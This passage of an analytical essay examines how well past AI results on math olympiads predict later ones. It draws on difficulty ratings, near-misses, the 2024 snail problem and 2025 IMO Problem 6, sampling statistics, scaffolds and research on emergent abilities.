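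Burnham was arguably more optimistic than the markets that some AI would win gold. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance, higher than Manifold's 45%, though his estimate applied only if Google released a result. He was wrong about which kind of system would win, and a question about whether any AI would win gold would not have shown that mistake.

These results are not enough to rank the approaches. Yudkowsky's win at most doubles the odds that he is the better forecaster, and perhaps raises them by less, because he and Christiano had searched for a topic on which they disagreed, and Christiano said that neither had thought about it very carefully. The domain experts gave gold almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

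A longer record would make it easier to judge the forecasts' accuracy. If a forecaster gives each of twenty independent events a 5% chance and is right, four or more will happen less than 2% of the time, compared with about 59% if the true chance is 20%. The IMO takes place once a year and has two hard-slot problems, so collecting twenty results would take a decade even if each problem counted as a separate test.

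## How far can one generation's results predict the next?

One generation's results are a fair guide to which olympiad problems later models will solve first, but a poor guide to how soon. A forecaster can extrapolate from how long people take to solve a problem, how hard they rate it, or how close current models come to solving it. In mid-2025, the last two measures suggested that Problem 6 of that year's IMO would be among the last problems solved. A model solved it within about six months, which neither measure had suggested.

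### Human solving time

When Alexander Wei announced OpenAI's gold-medal result in July 2025, he ordered four sets of problems by how long top humans take per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. Each time is ten times the previous one, so the next step would be problems that take 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours.

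The top two rungs of Wei's ladder roughly match the time each exam allows per problem, which is 12 minutes for the AIME and 90 for the IMO. All six IMO problems therefore share a rung, although in 2025 the experimental models solved five of them and made no progress on the other. The ladder can't show the differences between easy, medium and hard problems that Burnham's forecast was about. It also has no dates, and Wei presented it after his model had reached the top rung.

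Solving time is hard to define for problems above IMO level. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Erdős's conjectures. One problem, from 1980, was nearly identical to a problem from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese IMO team. It had supposedly been open for decades, but the Chinese examiners had considered it suitable for school students.

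Background knowledge matters too. Aletheia scored 93% on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, but it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and about 82% of those solutions were correct. A specialist might solve such an exercise faster than an IMO problem, while someone outside the field might need weeks to learn the background.

### Human difficulty ratings

In 2025, Epoch AI combined the Art of Problem Solving's 10-point scale with Chen's ratings and checked the difficulty levels at which models had solved problems. It distinguished solving a problem at least once from solving it reliably.

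| Level | Problems | Results by late summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | AIME Problems 1–13 | Several released models scored above 95% |
| 6 | AIME Problems 14–15 | GPT-5 scored 69% and solved each problem at least once in four attempts |
| 7 | Olympiad problems with MOHS 5–15 | Released models had solved all five at least once; the gold-medal models solved all three from the IMO |
| 8 | Olympiad problems with MOHS 20–35 | The gold-medal models solved both from the IMO; xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy solved both from the USAMO |
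| 9 | Olympiad problems with MOHS 40–50 | No language model had solved either of the two |

Epoch AI attributed the gaps at levels 6 and 7 to a lack of reliability, since at least one attempt at every problem had succeeded. This suggested that the next models would solve problems at these levels reliably, a forecast that held up well. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 had lost only 2 of 42 points on the USAMO, and GPT-5.5 had scored 96.7% on the basic part of IMO-ProofBench.

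The analysis gives no such guidance for level 9. A success rate of zero doesn't show whether a model needs slightly more skill or far more. Epoch AI also had only three problems at this level, even after adding one from the 2024 IMO.

The levels are also too broad for forecasting single problems. Level 8 looked nearly saturated, but it includes the snail problem from the 2024 IMO, which the public version of Deep Think never solved in Epoch AI's test.

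More detailed difficulty ratings don't necessarily improve predictions. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of short-answer problems, problem writers rated how much background knowledge, precision and creativity their problems required. In its evaluation of Deep Think, Epoch AI found correlations of −0.22, −0.24 and −0.09 between these ratings and the model's success. Even the strongest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success. The difficulty tiers were more useful, since Deep Think solved about half of the easiest tier and a smaller share of each harder one. Human ratings can sort large groups of problems by difficulty, but they are much less informative about any one problem.

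### Near-misses

Near-misses correctly predicted success on Problems 3, 4 and 5 of the 2025 IMO, where Gemini 2.5 Pro earned substantial credit and the experimental models found full solutions.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar case in research mathematics. At first, no model could compute a certain family of constants in arithmetic geometry, but the attempts visibly improved as the researchers allowed more computation. Google's gold-medal model eventually found the answer. A trend like this is a better sign of later success than one promising attempt.

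But a problem can be solved soon even when other models earn no partial credit on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both averaged 0.0 on Problem 2 of the 2025 IMO, but the experimental models solved it during the contest.

Work that looks like progress can also lead towards a false conclusion. *STAR-PólyaMath* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of hard short-answer problems, which asks for the largest constant k such that an inequality holds for every polygon made of grid squares. The answer is 1/2, but GPT-5.5 found it in only one of eight runs. In one failed run, it found a family of shapes whose ratio approaches 3/4 and claimed to have proved that no shape has a lower ratio.

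The researchers' scaffold initially made the same mistake. It counted the squares in these shapes correctly and found no counterexample among shapes of up to ten squares, then ran out of time in three attempts to prove the false bound. A reader of this work might reasonably have thought that only the last step was missing. The scaffold recovered when a supervising model, which kept a record of all the failures, abandoned the bound and triggered a new search.

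Partial credit from model graders can also be too generous, as Moshkov and colleagues found on the two hard problems of the 2026 IMO.

### Two problems with almost no progress

If near-misses predict success, problems on which models made almost no progress should take longer to solve. Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO (the snail problem) and Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO allow a rough test.

Epoch AI reported that no AI system had earned even partial credit on Problem 6, the tiling problem with one uncovered square in each row and column. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a formal system that proved every other problem on the exam. For problems with an unknown answer, a language model with programming tools first suggested candidates. Suggesting the right one is difficult when the answer is as unexpected as Problem 6's 2,112.

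In November 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* described applying AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs, to part of the problem. The agent had to write a program that tiles a grid of any size, and the program's score depended on the number of tiles it used. The researchers didn't ask AlphaEvolve to prove that no tiling uses fewer tiles, because it couldn't handle that part.

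A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Reasoning*, reported a full solution by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with human guidance. On its own, GPT-5 gave the obvious wrong answer, 4,048. A person then told it to check small grids with code, and it found these minimum numbers of tiles:

| Grid size n | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 11 |

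GPT-5 next guessed (3n − 1)/2, rounded down. This formula fits every value in the table but fails at n = 9, where it gives 13 and the minimum is 12. The person pointed out that 2025 is 45² and suggested looking at perfect squares. GPT-5 then found the right formula for perfect squares,

n + 2√n − 3,

which gives 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112.

Gemini 3 Pro supplied the argument that no tiling uses fewer:

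1. Choose a set of covered squares such that any rectangle containing two of them also contains an uncovered square. No tile can cover two squares from this set, so the tiling needs at least as many tiles as the set has squares.
2. Go down the rows and write down the column of each uncovered square. By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, the lengths of the longest increasing and longest decreasing subsequences of this list have a product of at least n. For n = 2025, their sum is therefore at least 90.
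3. Choose one square next to each of the 2,025 uncovered ones, and use the two subsequences to choose 87 more. This makes 2,112.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models already knew enough and needed only general guidance. But the suggestion about perfect squares pointed to the key pattern, much as Burnham's hint supplied the trick for Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO. The solution also took several sessions, and official solutions had been public for months.

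Feng and colleagues reported the earliest known solution to the problem without human help. A January 2026 version of Deep Think produced it without tools or internet access, using a very large amount of computation. The researchers ran the model only once per problem at each level of computation, which limited their ability to pick a lucky attempt. The model's knowledge cutoff was before the 2025 IMO, but they did not rule out that it had seen the problem.

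Other models took longer to solve Problem 6. In May 2026, the STAR-PólyaMath scaffold solved it with GPT-5.5 after abandoning two plans, in a run that lasted 8 hours and 18 minutes. The same month, Li and colleagues reported that SU-01 still failed it with a scaffold. In June, *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, listed it as unsolved by every model tested.

The snail problem went unsolved for longer. AlphaProof made no progress on it in 2024, and reasoning models failed in 2025 even when Burnham told them the answer. The January 2026 version of Deep Think solved it completely. This is weaker evidence than the solution to Problem 6, because the model's knowledge cutoff was after the 2024 IMO and it may have seen a solution. But the public 2025 version of Deep Think could also have seen one and still failed, so exposure alone was not enough.

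The table compares these two problems with others that models solved sooner. The dates are for the earliest known solutions, so the true waits may be shorter.

| Problem | MOHS | Earlier signs of progress | First solved by | Wait after the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 IMO, Problems 4 and 5 | 15 | Substantial partial credit | Experimental models, July 2025 | None |
| 2025 IMO, Problem 2 | 20 | Almost none from released models | Experimental models, July 2025 | None |
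| 2025 USAMO, Problem 2 | 30 | Could justify the key reduction but not find it | Deep Think, May 2025 | 2 months |
| 2024 IMO, Problem 5 | 35 | None, even when given the answer | Deep Think, January 2026 | 18 months |
| 2025 IMO, Problem 6 | 50 | None | Deep Think, January 2026 | 6 months |

The two problems with no progress took the longest. For Problem 6, the difficulty rating alone would have predicted that. The snail problem is a better test because its rating is only one step above that of the USAMO problem, which models solved after two months. In this case, the lack of progress gave information that the rating did not. The 18 months somewhat overstate the wait, since reasoning models were not yet available in July 2024.

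Neither wait was long, though. Epoch AI wrote in August 2025 that the failure on Problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress, and a model solved the problem about five months later. A score of zero did not mean here that success was several years away. The same model solved both problems, so they are closer to one test of the method than two.

### Six problems are a small sample

Chance alone can hide a real improvement from one olympiad to the next. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of six problems independently, the standard deviation of the share it solves is

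√(0.6 × 0.4 / 6) = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. The model solves 3.6 problems on average, but it will solve two or fewer about 18% of the time and five or six about 23% of the time.

Suppose its predecessor had a 40% chance on each problem and took a different olympiad. The newer model would solve fewer problems than the older one about 16% of the time and the same number about 18% of the time. About a third of such comparisons would show no progress despite a large real gain. Reducing the standard deviation of one model's score to 5 percentage points would take 96 problems, or 16 olympiads.

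These figures assume that all six problems are equally hard for the model. If its chances of solving them are 100% on two problems, 60% on two and 20% on two, the average is still 60% but the standard deviation falls to about 15 points. But difficulty also varies from year to year, as the lopsided 2025 IMO showed.

### Hard for people, manageable for machines

AlphaProof's results at the 2024 IMO show that a problem's difficulty for humans can be a poor guide to whether a machine will solve it. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, AlphaProof learned to find formal proofs by training on millions of automatically translated problems. When attempting the hardest problems, it also generated millions of variations and learned from those. It solved Problems 1, 2 and 6, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither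 system solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

Only five contestants fully solved Problem 6, which was about functions that satisfy at least one of two equations. Human solutions build up general properties of these functions. Burnham found that AlphaProof's proof did almost none of this. It applied the condition repeatedly, split the problem into a very large number of cases, and worked through them all. This is exhausting for a person but suits a system that checks every step automatically.

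The snail problem has a lower rating and requires no advanced mathematics, but AlphaProof was much less suited to it. According to Burnham, Google's researchers needed more than a day to write the problem in Lean, because Lean had no convenient way to express a strategy. AlphaProof also relied on a language model to suggest possible answers, which it then tried to prove or refute. When Burnham asked o4-mini-high for 300 likely answers to the snail problem, the list didn't include the correct answer, 3.

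Going by Chen's ratings, a system that solved a 40 should have solved a 35 as well. The case analysis was also a poor guide to what Google's next system would do. A Google representative said the company had used AlphaProof to generate training data for Deep Think, but the public version still failed Problem 6.

### Changes between generations and differences within them

Forecasters who extrapolate from the current model assume that the next one will be an improved version of it, but developers often change their methods without telling anyone in advance. Between the 2024 and 2025 contests, Google switched from formal systems such as AlphaProof to a general model that wrote proofs in natural language (Google DeepMind, 2025), so a forecast based on AlphaProof's strengths would have been about the wrong kind of system.

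The change from the July 2025 version of Deep Think to the January 2026 version was less visible but also large. Feng and colleagues found that more computation substantially raised scores on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench before the gains levelled off. The newer model matched the older one's scores with about a hundredth of the computation, which Feng and colleagues attribute to technical improvements they don't describe in detail. An outsider could not have predicted this gain in efficiency, even knowing exactly how the older model responded to more computation.

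Models available at the same time also differ widely. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 IMO. Models audited the proofs, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in Anthropic's own coding agent and in the AutoFyn scaffold. Models below the frontier failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs in the same two setups. A forecaster who had seen only those 18 runs would have thought that no model of that generation could solve the problem.

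A scaffold's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. Switching to AutoFyn from the developer's own agent raised GLM 5.2's average score from 20.7 to 32.0 points but GPT-5.6 Sol's by only 2 points. On the 2025 IMO, the STAR-PólyaMath scaffold raised GPT-5.5's score from 70.8% to 88.7% but Claude Opus 4.7's only from 70.2% to 72.0%.

Newer models do not improve on every problem or every exam. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 averaged 78.6% on the 2025 IMO, while its successor, GPT-5.5, averaged 70.8%. The drop may be chance, because each model had only four runs. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on the 2026 USAMO. In Epoch AI's evaluation of Deep Think, the mathematician Dan Romik gave the model a problem that he thought required original thinking. Deep Think failed to solve it, although the older and generally weaker o3-mini had once succeeded.

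### Research on predicting abilities

Researchers have studied the related question of whether results from smaller language models predict those of larger ones. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that were absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps in models' abilities come from how researchers score answers. If an answer counts as right only when every part is right, the success rates of its parts multiply. For an answer with 20 independent parts, raising the success rate per part from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99% raises the overall rate from 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. The ability seems to appear suddenly even though each part improves gradually. When Schaeffer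 and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the improvement looked much smoother.

Whether a model fully solves an olympiad problem is a similar all-or-nothing measure, so this argument supports looking at near-misses, except when one step is a bottleneck.

Jason Wei replied that people often want exact answers, so a jump in exact answers still matters even if another measure rises smoothly. Changing the score also doesn't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that performance on some tasks stayed near chance until the model's error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when they used smoother scores.

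In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues examined why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model's score depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the right option's probability rises from 30% to 40%, but one wrong option rises from 25% to 45%. The model now picks the wrong option, even though it gives the right one a higher probability than before. Something similar could happen with proofs. A model may get better at the steps of a correct solution to Problem 6 and still submit an argument for the wrong answer, 4,048, because it rates that argument as more convincing.

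Training current models directly on a task can give some advance warning of what later models will be able to do. Snell and colleagues reported in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that extra training on a task made the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases, this let them predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. A comparable test for olympiads would train current models on proofs and see which hard problems they begin to solve.

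Later evidence suggests that such predictions often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing results and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment could alter the pattern completely. Successive olympiad models differ much more, in training data, rewards, thinking time and scaffolds, so their results should be even harder to extrapolate.
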